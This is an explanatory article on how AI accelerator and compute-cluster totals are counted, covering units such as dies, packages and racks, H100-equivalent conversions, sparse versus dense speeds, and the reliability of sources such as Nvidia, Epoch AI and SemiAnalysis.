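# Counting AI accelerators and compute clusters: definitions, sources and verification of hardware totals

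## What is being counted, and who counts it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work in training and running neural networks. Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known. Others include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Large companies install these chips by the hundred thousand. The supply of chips limits how large a model anyone can train and how many users it can serve, so people want to know how many a company has sold, how many a country holds and how many are at one site. Nobody keeps an official register, so a published total is usually either a statement by a company with a commercial interest in the number or an estimate by an outsider.

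Three totals from one week of October 2025 are not comparable. On 23 October the AI developer Anthropic announced in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* that it planned to use up to one million TPUs. A few days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments of Blackwell, the company's current generation of chips, at 6 million units over four quarters, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025). On 29 October Amazon announced that Project Rainier, a cluster that Anthropic uses, was running with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips.

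Huang counted a year of sales to all buyers worldwide, and a Blackwell "unit" could be a finished module or one of the two silicon dies inside it, which changes the total by a factor of two. Anthropic gave an upper limit on the capacity it intended to rent. Google Cloud (2025) also used "up to" and expected the capacity to come online during 2026. Only Amazon described machines already in operation, and sources disagree about where they are. Amazon says Rainier is spread across several data centers in the United States, whereas SiliconANGLE (2025) put all of the nearly 500,000 chips in seven buildings on a single campus near Lake Michigan.

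### From die to data center

The smallest unit anyone counts is a die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The manufacturer mounts one or more compute dies, together with memory, in a package, which is the finished module as sold and what "one chip" most naturally means. Several packages go into a server along with ordinary processors and networking parts, and servers stack in a rack. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell packages, which contain 144 compute dies. A cluster is a group of accelerators networked to work together, and a data center is the building or buildings that house the machines and supply their power and cooling.

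A cluster can span several data centers, and a data center can hold unrelated machines. *AI Data Centers*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, which publishes open datasets on AI hardware, treats buildings as a single data center if they are near each other (less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network connects them.

Writers can easily confuse one unit with another. On its page about Rainier, Amazon counts 16 Trainium2 chips to a server and four servers, or 64 chips, to an "UltraServer", but then describes Rainier as tens of thousands of UltraServers. Half a million chips would fill only about 7,800 UltraServers. They would fill about 31,000 plain servers, which is probably what the writer meant. Nvidia sometimes gives its output in racks. In August 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, spoke of roughly 1,000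 racks a week, as Wccftech reported, which comes to 72,000 packages a week if every rack was an NVL72.

A count of chips also ignores differences in their speed. Speed is usually measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), the number of additions or multiplications a chip can do in a second, and is normally quoted at the chip's peak. The figure means little without the number format, because a chip can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, with some loss of precision. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and Epoch AI divides other chips' peaks by that number to express a mixed fleet in "H100-equivalents" (H100e). Amazon credits a single Trainium2 with "trillions of calculations a second" without giving the format, which is too vague to be much use for comparison.

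The other common measure is electrical power. IT power is the electrical capacity that serves the computing equipment alone, and total facility power adds cooling, power losses and lighting. For the 96 sites in its data-center dataset, Epoch AI gives 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total facility power. Actual consumption averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so a single site can correctly be described by three or four different megawatt figures. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, uses another measure in its quarterly filing, "nameplate compute draw", which is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their power draw. The figure for June 2026 is 1.4 gigawatts, according to Heffernan's market commentary *SpaceX*.

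Which site is largest depends on the measure. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power in Epoch AI's data, at 1,037 megawatts. It ranks third by computing speed, behind SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis and Oracle's site at Abilene, Texas, because it performs fewer 8-bit operations per second for each watt.

### Who publishes the counts

Chipmakers know best how many chips they have sold, but their accounts mostly omit the number. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). The data center figure includes networking equipment as well as GPUs, so calculating the number of chips means subtracting the other sales and dividing by an estimated price per chip.

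Unit counts come from executives' keynotes and investor calls, where the wording is looser than in company accounts. In October 2025 Huang spoke of $500 billion in revenue from Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, over the next five quarters. Wccftech reported Nvidia's later explanation that the sum included networking products and covered shipments over all of 2025 and 2026, and that 30 percent of it had already shipped. In September 2026 Huang expected to sell twice as many chips the following year, although Nvidia had guided to revenue growth of 70 percent, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year*. Both can be true if the average chip brings in about 15 percent less revenue, or if he was counting something other than GPUs. Dollar figures in company accounts deserve more trust than executives' remarks, because executives want to impress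 shareholders and the law is stricter about accounts than about keynotes.

A chipmaker also loses track of its chips once it sells them. It records the sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that this customer may be a firm that assembles servers for somebody else.

Cloud companies and AI developers know what hardware they have far better than any outsider can, and they publish it when doing so helps them win customers, reassure lenders or look ahead of a rival. Plans are the easiest to announce. Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, told analysts in November 2025 that the infrastructure projects Nvidia had announced in a single quarter came to five million GPUs, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026*. The chipmaker, the cloud company and its tenant may all announce the same future chip, so adding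 their totals together risks counting it more than once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the arrangements by which AI companies rent particular data centers as often secret.

Some analysts sell estimates that fill these gaps. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, maintains a model of accelerator production and of where the chips go. Omdia, a technology market-research firm, and the research departments of investment banks produce estimates for their own clients. Clients get the model, but only selected numbers are made public, often without the working. In late 2026 SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware had reached China despite US export restrictions, but gave no chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* calculated one from a guess that the gigawatts referred to the chips' rated power. The result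 was about 2.1 million chips if all were H200s rated at 700 watts, or 1.5 million if all were newer B200s rated at 1,000 watts. The headline gave the count as "up to 1.5 million", although that is the bottom of the range.

Epoch AI releases its data for free and publishes its methods. One dataset estimates sales by five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), a second allocates those chips to owners, and a third estimates what five American AI developers use. A fourth tracks individual data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that this fourth dataset covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

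Epoch AI has some credibility because it does not sell chips, but its sales and ownership figures are not an independent check on the other sources. It builds them from vendors' accounts, company remarks and the analysts' publicly available work. Other publications then repeat its estimates. Business Today's *Nvidia after Jensen Huang* puts Nvidia's computing capacity at 18.3 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026, citing Bloomberg Economics. Bloomberg Economics took the number from Epoch AI, which works largely from Nvidia's revenue, so all three sources give the same estimate.

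The TOP500, a list of supercomputers published twice a year since 1993, comes closest to a measured ranking. Operators run a standard test, solving a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and submit the resulting speed. The test suits machines for scientific simulation, but AI work mostly uses 8 or 16 bits. Submission is also voluntary, and most commercial AI clusters never appear on the list.

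Governments collect more information about data centers' electricity use and emissions than about their chips. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup generators. The permit file gives their number and capacity, which outsiders can use to help estimate the site's power. Applicants file for what they plan to build, so a permit is better evidence of what is planned than of what is running. Public utilities don't always disclose power figures either. When the Tennessee Valley Authority connected Colossus 2 to its grid in late 2026, Musk claimed almost a gigawatt of additional power, but the utility did not confirm a figure, according to Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*.

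### What people do with the totals

Epoch AI compiles its ownership figures mainly for researchers, policymakers and the general public, because computing capacity has implications for AI progress and society. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) treats growth in computing capacity for research and training as a crucial ingredient in better models, so it tracks the leading developers. Policy writers also use the totals. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* imagines Europe tripling its share of the world's AI compute from 5 to 15 percent by 2031, a target that depends on the 5 percent estimate being accurate.

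SemiAnalysis's gigawatt figures matter politically because officials who restrict chip exports want to know how many chips the other side has despite the restrictions. Comparisons between sites inform the same debate. For example, Epoch AI's overview *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

Energy planners need total facility power, and a figure that measures something else can badly mislead them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives over 10 gigawatts for all the chips it tracked at the start of 2026, but that includes only the power the chips themselves draw. Servers, networks and cooling roughly double it.

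Investors use the totals too, although Epoch AI says its sales data are not intended for financial analysis. In *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*, Duprey (2026) wrote that Nvidia shipped 2,957,362 H100e in the last quarter of 2025. The figure has seven digits because Epoch AI leaves some estimates unrounded to make sums slightly more accurate. In *AI Chip Sales*, it warns against reading these digits as precise and gives a typical margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. That margin would put the true number between about 2 million and 4.4 million, though the range may be narrower because the Nvidia estimates are Epoch AI's firmest.

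### Five questions for any total

A total is of little use for any of these purposes until a reader can answer five questions about it.

1. Which unit? It may be dies, packages, racks, H100-equivalents or watts. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy 2 million more GPUs, which TweakTown's *Amazon triples its NVIDIA AI GPU order to 3 million chips* (2026) added to an earlier order of one million. The new chips alone belong to three product lines of different speeds, so even a correct count of them leaves the computing capacity open.

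2. Which status? Chips can be planned, ordered, delivered, installed or operational. On 25 September 2026 Musk listed 780,000 chips at Colossus 1 and 2 and another 660,000 to come by late December, the last 220,000 of them only "if we get lucky". Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, ran the two together in a headline about 1.44 million "in operation". Heffernan cites Epoch AI's database for 1,632 megawatts "live" at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, yet no Meta site is among the five largest that Epoch AI itself lists. Somebody along the way probably took planned capacity for running capacity.

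3. Which date? A stock on a given day and a flow over a year are different quantities, and Huang's 6 million was a flow. Amazon's 2 million GPUs arrive over about two years, until the middle of 2028, by which time some of the chips it owns today may be out of service.

4. Which place? A name can cover more ground from one year to the next. Colossus 2 began in Memphis, and Musk now includes under it two sites across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, with room for some 420,000 chips, as ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* reports.

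5. Whose chips? SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and Anthropic rents all of it, more than 220,000 GPUs, according to Heffernan. Those chips belong to SpaceX in a list of owners and to Anthropic in a list of users, and anyone who adds the two lists together counts them twice.

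## What counts as one chip

Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in a rack called the GB200 NVL72 or its upgraded GB300 version. Each rack has 18 compute trays with two superchips apiece, and each superchip is a board that joins one Grace CPU to two Blackwell GPUs. Since each GPU is a package of two dies, a rack contains 36 superchips, 72 GPUs and 144 dies, and a figure such as "50,000" means a different amount of hardware depending on which unit is counted.

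| Unit | Number in one rack | Packages in 50,000 of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Rack (GB200 NVL72) | 1 | 3,600,000 |
| Superchip (GB200) | 36 | 100,000 |
| Package (B200) | 72 | 50,000 |
| Compute die | 144 | 25,000 |

Strictly, a GB200 is a superchip with two GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" means 100,000 GPUs. But many people use the name for a single GPU, in which case the same phrase means 50,000 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources write something like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 B200 GPUs. This is a rule of thumb based on experience, and Epoch AI still cross-checks each case.

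A reported contract value will often show whether the buyer meant superchips or GPU packages. HSBC analysts, whose estimates Epoch AI collects, put a GB200 superchip at $60,000 to $70,000, or $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU. At those prices, 50,000 superchips cost $3 billion to $3.5 billion, and 50,000 packages cost half as much. Nobody uses "50,000 GB200 NVL72" in its literal sense of 50,000 racks, which would hold more Blackwell GPUs than Nvidia had shipped to all its customers outside China by October 2025.

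### Huang's new rule

Until 2025 Nvidia called each package a GPU, which is why a rack with 72 packages is named NVL72. At the company's GTC conference on 18 March 2025, Jensen Huang said this "was wrong". According to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he objected that it muddled the naming of NVLink, the high-speed network that connects the GPUs in a rack. He said Nvidia would count each die in a package as a GPU from then on, but would not rename Blackwell.

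Nvidia named its next generation of racks by the new rule. SiliconANGLE listed the Rubin rack as "Vera Rubin NVL144", due in the second half of 2026. Huang called the rack for Rubin Ultra, due a year later, NVLink 576. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) pointed out in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, written for SemiAnalysis, that the NVL144 would have 72 packages, as many as the GB200 NVL72, in the same rack design. The NVL576 would have 144 packages of four dies each. The number in its name is eight times that of the NVL72, but the rack would have only twice the packages and four times the dies.

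Patel and colleagues listed this as the third rule of "Jensen math". The other two rules also double a headline figure. Nvidia quotes arithmetic speeds that assume many of the numbers in the calculation are zero, and it adds together a link's bandwidth in both directions.

Huang's rule of counting dies has some merit, because the number of dies in a package varies. A package held one compute die in Hopper (the generation of the H100), holds two in Blackwell and was to hold four in Rubin Ultra. But dies also vary in size. AMD builds its MI300X from eight small compute dies, and Patel and colleagues joked that by the same logic AMD could advertise a server of eight MI300Xs as 64 GPUs. Halving a Blackwell GPU count also does not always give the number of packages. Patel and colleagues described a planned server, the B300 NVL16, that has 16 packages of one die each and replaces an older design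 with eight packages of two.

### Six million and twenty million

At Nvidia's October 2025 event, Huang put sales at 6 million Blackwells. He also expected 20 million GPUs from Blackwell and early Rubin through 2026, and compared both figures with 4 million Hopper GPUs over that generation's lifetime. All three figures exclude China.

When Jensen Huang says in the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October* that Nvidia had shipped 6 million "of the Blackwells", he is counting dies. Each package holds two, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages. Epoch AI found this in the small print of his slide, where Nvidia noted that Blackwell and Rubin are two GPUs per chip. From the speech alone, a listener could reasonably have concluded that Nvidia had shipped 12 million GPUs, because Huang says a little later that each Blackwell has two GPUs in one large package.

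Production rates also support 3 million packages rather than 6 million. At the roughly 72,000 packages a week that Nvidia was producing in 2025, 3 million would take about 42 weeks and 6 million about 83, and Huang was describing roughly a year of production. This check is rough because some Blackwells go into other servers and output was lower at the start, but the gap is wide. Epoch AI's estimate from Nvidia's revenue, about 2.5 million packages, is also much closer to 3 million.

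Huang's sales total counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs, but in the same keynote he described the Blackwell rack as having 72 GPUs. A customer who buys one of these racks therefore adds 144 GPUs to Nvidia's total.

The 20 million also has to be halved, because Rubin packages hold two compute dies, as Blackwell packages do. The result is 10 million packages. The $500 billion in revenue that Huang announced with the figure supports this, since it comes to $25,000 for each of the 20 million or $50,000 for each of 10 million packages. Epoch AI's price ranges for Blackwell packages run from $33,000 to $49,000, and the $500 billion included networking equipment, so $50,000 per package fits reasonably well and $25,000 is too low.

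Hopper's total is 4 million whether you count dies or packages, because each Hopper package has one compute die. The 20 million figure is five times that total in dies, but only two and a half times in packages.

### The comparison with Hopper

At its March 2025 keynote, Nvidia showed a slide comparing the 1.3 million Hopper GPUs that the four largest cloud companies bought in 2024 with 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs for the same companies in 2025, or 2.8 times as many. An investors' forum thread, *Blackwell sold 3x the 12 months number of Hopper GPUs, GTC*, discusses the slide.

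Investors in the thread were trying to forecast revenue and struggled to interpret the 3.6 million figure. One took it as two months of sales, which implied annual revenue of $756 billion from four customers. He rightly called that absurd and concluded that the 3.6 million must be orders for the whole year. Another investor first treated the 3.6 million as dies, which brings the growth down to about 1.5 times. The investor then edited the post to assume instead that each of the 3.6 million contained two chips, which gave 7.2 million chips and a monthly rate 26 times Hopper's.

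The first reading in that post, that the 3.6 million are dies, is very probably right. If they were packages, four companies would have accounted for more Blackwells by March than Nvidia had shipped to everyone outside China by late October. As dies, they make 1.8 million packages, which is 1.4 times the earlier 1.3 million (the post's 1.5 comes from halving a rounded 3).

Nvidia's ratio of 2.8 is defensible because a Hopper has one die, so the slide compared dies with dies. But a reader who takes "GPU" to mean the product a customer buys would wrongly conclude that the cloud companies nearly tripled the number of chips they were buying. Also, the Hopper figure covers a finished year, while the Blackwell figure seems to consist largely of orders.

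### Back to packages in 2026

Nvidia had changed the names again by its GTC keynote on 16 March 2026. In its *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote, the Rubin rack is "Vera Rubin NVLink 72", and the new rack for Rubin Ultra connects 144 GPUs. Both numbers match the package counts that Patel and colleagues had given a year earlier. Huang also said that "one Rubin chip" has 288 gigabytes of memory, which is the capacity of the whole package. Nvidia is evidently counting Rubin racks by the package again.

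| Rack | Name in March 2025 | Name in March 2026 | Packages | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | NVL144 | NVL72 | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra | NVL576 | NVL144 | 144 | 576, on the 2025 design |

Because of the reversal, "NVL144" means a rack of 72 Rubin packages in a 2025 document and a rack of 144 larger Rubin Ultra packages in a 2026 one. "NVLink 576" used to mean 144 packages, but now refers to a group of the smaller racks joined by optical links. If each rack has 72 GPUs, the group has eight racks and 576 packages. Any Rubin figure copied from an old roadmap therefore needs the roadmap's date.

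However, a rack's name doesn't show how sales totals count GPUs. In October 2025 Huang called the Rubin rack a third-generation NVLink 72, but he counted the four packages in one of its trays as eight GPUs. A future total for Rubin sales could count each package as either one GPU or two.

### The same problem at Huawei

Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two dies in one package, and its predecessor, the 910B, has one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs in 2024, then about 200,000 and 600,000 in 2025. Output rose from 450,000 to 800,000 packages, a factor of 1.8, and from 500,000 to 1.4 million dies, a factor of 2.8.

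Here the die count reflects the growth in computing power better than the package count, which would have missed much of it. Epoch AI's estimate of those chips' computing power, in H100-equivalents, rose 2.9 times, because each half of a 910C is at least as fast as a 910B.

The choice of unit also affects how far analysts seem to disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while the research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The two totals differ by 15 percent when counted in packages (805,000 and 700,000) and by 39 percent when counted in dies (about 1.46 million and 1.05 million).

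### Which chips are in the count

A chip count also depends on which products it includes. Huang said in March 2026 that Nvidia had built up "hundreds of millions" of GPUs and computing systems that run CUDA, its programming platform. The two generations that dominate AI data centers, Hopper and Blackwell, totaled about 7 million packages outside China by October 2025. Most of the rest are not data-center chips. Gaming cards run CUDA, and some people use them for small AI projects, but they are poorly suited to large ones. Epoch AI leaves them out, along with Nvidia's chips for workstations and self-driving cars.

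Leaving a product out of a count based on revenue can inflate the count of other products. The L40 is a lower-grade data-center GPU that Nvidia released in 2023. Epoch AI rounds its sales down to zero because there is little information about them, but Nvidia's revenue still includes those sales, so the calculation converts them into H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At Epoch AI's average H100 price for that year, about $30,700, that would add between 65,000 and 98,000 nonexistent H100s, an error of about 2 percent of the estimated 4.3 million Hoppers.

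Small chips can distort a unit count. Amazon reported 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in early 2026. It also has an older stock of first-generation Trainium and of Inferentia, a chip it designed for running finished models. Epoch AI estimates that between 200,000 and a million of these older chips were made in 2024, each about 30 percent as powerful as a Trainium2. Adding 200,000 of them raises Amazon's chip count by 14 percent and its computing power by 4 percent, while adding a million raises the count by 71 percent and the computing power by 21 percent. The uncertainty about the older chips therefore affects a unit count much more than an estimate of computing power.

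Meta's own MTIA chips are a more extreme case. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of them, and Epoch AI thinks most were early versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If that fraction is a tenth, a company with 300,000 H100s that adds 300,000 such chips can truthfully say it has doubled its number of AI accelerators, although its computing power has risen by only 10 percent.

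Including small chips can also hide growth. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, reports only total units across all its products, including tiny chips for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI estimates that these tiny chips brought in about 470 yuan each in 2024, compared with more than 46,000 for Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. It also estimates that they made up over a third of the 39,000 units sold that year but well under 1 percent of the revenue. Cambricon's total unit sales tripled in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that sales of the Siyuan 590 alone grew 4.4-fold.

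Epoch AI also leaves out Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. It believes all the chips it omits make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, though it describes its research on most of these companies as limited and shallow. Part of its reasoning is that it would have heard more about any maker that had reached AMD's scale. That is sensible, but a lack of news is limited evidence, especially for companies like Microsoft that make chips for their own use and have no need to advertise them.

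Nvidia will soon make it harder to say what counts as one chip. It now sells a rack of chips based on the designs of Groq, a start-up whose technology it licensed. The rack works alongside Rubin when a model is generating text, and Huang expected to ship it from about the third quarter of 2026. Each chip has 500 megabytes of memory, so it takes 576 of them to match the memory of a single Rubin package. If Nvidia includes them in a total of "AI chips shipped", that total could rise very quickly and would be a poor measure of how many GPUs it had sold.

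## Adding unlike chips together: the H100-equivalent

A Blackwell does about eight times as many operations per second as an A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip until late 2022. The H100-equivalent (H100e) puts such unlike chips on one scale, with the H100's own speed as the divisor:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch AI counts one million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100e because each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. A chip's dense speed is its speed when it carries out every multiplication in a calculation, including those where one of the numbers is zero. Nvidia usually advertises a higher speed that leaves out the zeros, and confusing the two is probably the easiest way to get a conversion wrong.

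### Why the datasheet figure must be halved

Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists the 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice the figure in the formula. According to a footnote, this is the speed "with sparsity", and the speed without it is half as high.

*Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021), by Nvidia researchers, describes the technique. A neural network's weights are the stored numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. If at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero, the chip can store only the other two, along with their positions, and skip the multiplications for the two zeros. It then processes the same matrix in half the time, and Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them.

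Ordinary networks do not have zeros in this pattern, so a developer has to add them. In the Nvidia researchers' method, the developer trains the network normally, sets the surplus weights to zero and then repeats the training with those zeros fixed. This speeds up the finished model but adds a second round of training. Using sparsity to speed up training itself is harder, and Lockwood, in *structured sparsity*, calls it an area of active research. Finished models don't always get the full benefit. Nvidia reports that the Chinese company Tencent made its offline services 1.3 to 1.8 times faster, partly by storing numbers in fewer bits. Epoch AI halves the advertised speeds because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

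Using sparse speeds for both chips gives the same ratio as using dense speeds for both, because each sparse speed is double the dense one. Nvidia gives the GB200 NVL72 rack 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 10 quadrillion for each of its 72 packages. Dividing 10 by the H100's sparse speed of 3.958 gives 2.53, and so does dividing the dense speeds, 5 by 1.979. Mixing sparse and dense speeds doubles or halves the result. A Blackwell package's sparse speed divided by the H100's dense speed gives 5 H100e, and a TPUv7's dense speed divided by the H100's sparse speed gives 1.15.

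The mistake appears in careful writing too. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, gives the B200 a speed of 10 quadrillion "dense" 8-bit operations per second. SemiAnalysis lists 5 quadrillion for 8-bit operations and 10 quadrillion for 4-bit. The article concludes that a Blackwell chip is 20,000 times as fast as a microcontroller in a car, when the ratio should be about 10,000. The error doesn't undermine the article's argument, but it would double the H100-equivalent total for a group of Blackwells.

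Halving the speed with sparsity also doesn't always give the speed without it. For the newer GB300 rack, Nvidia gives a 4-bit speed of 1,440 quadrillion operations per second with sparsity and 1,080 without, so halving the first figure would understate the second by a third. Halving still works for the rack's 8-bit speed, which is used to calculate H100e.

### Converting a fleet

The table gives conversions for the chips that appear most often in published totals.

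| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip | Where the speed comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | Export-control rating, divided by 8 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 | 0.26 | Press report |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 | Published 8-bit speed |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 | Published 16-bit speeds, doubled |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 1,300 | 0.66 | Epoch AI's ratio, worked backwards |
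| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 | Reported 16-bit speeds, doubled |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | Datasheet, halved |
| Google TPUv7 | about 4,600 | 2.3 | Epoch AI's ratio, worked backwards |
| Nvidia B200 in a GB200 | 5,000 | 2.53 | Rack figure, divided by 72 and halved |

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. Its speed in the table comes from its "total processing performance", a rating that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H20's rating is 2,368, which gives 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

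Some of these conversions are less certain than others. The figures for Huawei's chips are ranges because Epoch AI found several published speeds for each chip. It found no 8-bit figure for the 910C and assumed that the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A B200 sold on its own is about 10 percent slower than one in a GB200, so it counts as roughly 2.3 H100e.

Chips differ enough in computing power that converting to H100-equivalents (H100e) can reverse a ranking by chip count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. The H20s come to 224,000 H100e and the 910Cs to 499,000, so the 910Cs, though fewer, have more than twice the total computing power.

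Two invented owners show the same thing for mixed fleets.

| Owner | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100,000 H20s | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| A: 60,000 A100s | 60,000 | 19,000 |
| A: 40,000 Ascend 910Cs | 40,000 | 31,000 |
| **A, total** | **200,000** | **65,000** |
| B: 30,000 H100s | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| B: 30,000 B200s in GB200s | 30,000 | 76,000 |
| **B, total** | **60,000** | **106,000** |

Owner A has more than three times as many AI chips as owner B, but about 60 percent of B's computing power. Using the sparse speed for B's Blackwells and the dense speed for everything else would inflate B's total to 182,000 H100e, nearly three times A's.

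### What the number format changes

An H100e figure from 2024 may not mean quite the same thing as one from 2026. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), an Epoch AI estimate of companies' chip holdings, compared chips by their 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's current datasets use 8-bit speed because developers now commonly train and run models in 8-bit formats.

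The change doesn't affect the ratio for most chips because they, like the H100, run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Each Blackwell GPU in a GB200 does 2.5 quadrillion dense 16-bit operations per second against the H100's 0.99 quadrillion, so the ratio is again 2.53.

Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is an exception, at least on the published figures. Its reported 16-bit speed of 345 trillion operations per second makes it worth 0.35 of an H100, while its reported 8-bit speed of 512 trillion makes it worth 0.26. Its export-control rating of 4,493 implies 562 trillion at 8 bits, or 0.28 of an H100. These figures don't fit the usual doubling of speed from 16 bits to 8, so either the chip does not double or one of the reports is wrong. On Epoch AI's estimate of 2025 sales, the choice of figure moves the year's total from about 29,000 H100e to 38,000.

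The 2024 estimate also differs because Epoch AI assumed that every Nvidia AI chip sold from 2023 onwards was an H100 and divided the revenue by an H100's price, instead of converting each model separately. This method works if buyers pay about the same per unit of speed for every model, which Epoch AI noted was not true of the H20.

An 8-bit number can be an integer (INT8) or a floating-point number (FP8). FP8 covers a much wider range of sizes, which makes it better suited to training. Epoch AI accepts either format and uses the higher speed. Both the A100 and the H100 can do fast INT8 arithmetic, and the H100 is about three times as fast. But Nvidia introduced FP8 with the H100's generation, so floating-point work on an A100 has to run at 16 bits. Nvidia says an H100 using FP8 is six times as fast as an A100 using 16 bits. The A100 is therefore worth about a third of an H100 for work that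 can use integers and a sixth for work that cannot.

The GB300 has the opposite weakness. Its rack does 720 quadrillion FP8 operations per second with sparsity but only 24 quadrillion in INT8. Converting with the INT8 figure would value each of its GPUs at less than a fifth of an H100, instead of the 2.5 H100s that the FP8 figure gives.

Developers are also moving to 4 bits, particularly for running finished models. Blackwell doubles its speed again at 4 bits, but the H100 gains nothing because it has no fast 4-bit arithmetic. Compared with an H100 at 8 bits, a GB200's Blackwell at 4 bits is about 5 times as fast and a GB300's is 7.6 times as fast, yet both count as 2.5 H100e. H100e totals therefore understate new chips wherever 4-bit arithmetic is good enough, and don't reflect the improvement from GB200 to GB300 at all.

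### What peak arithmetic leaves out

The main objection to H100e is that chips are often limited by something other than arithmetic speed, and a better number format would not change that. To produce each word of an answer, a chip must read billions of model weights from memory but do only a few calculations with each. If memory cannot deliver the weights fast enough, the arithmetic units sit idle. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip's memory supplies data, then matters more than peak speed.

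Chips with the same H100e value can have very different memory bandwidth. Epoch AI describes two versions of Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, that use the same compute die and so have the same H100e value. One has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The other has 4 terabytes per second. The table below assumes that the 950 runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4.

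| Chip | H100e | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Bandwidth per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| B200 in a GB200 | 2.53 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | 4 | 7.9 |

Memory capacity matters too, since a model that does not fit on one chip has to be spread over several. The H200 has 141 gigabytes to the H100's 80. Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, the extra memory could add about $4,000 to the H200's price, but the two chips count the same in H100e.

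The H20 is the usual example of a chip that H100e undervalues. Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to about 15 percent of an H200's but kept its memory bandwidth high. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models, though this is a judgment rather than a benchmark result. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise the total for the 1.5 million H20s in China from 224,000 H100e to 1.5 million.

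In its article on unequal compute, ChinaTalk uses the same objection to argue that China is weaker than its H100e total suggests. It imagines two countries with 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, many of them new, and the other has 7 million, most of them weak. (The conversions above put the second country somewhat below 2 million, but the argument does not depend on this.) ChinaTalk says the second country could not train the next generation of leading models, partly because its chips have older, slower memory.

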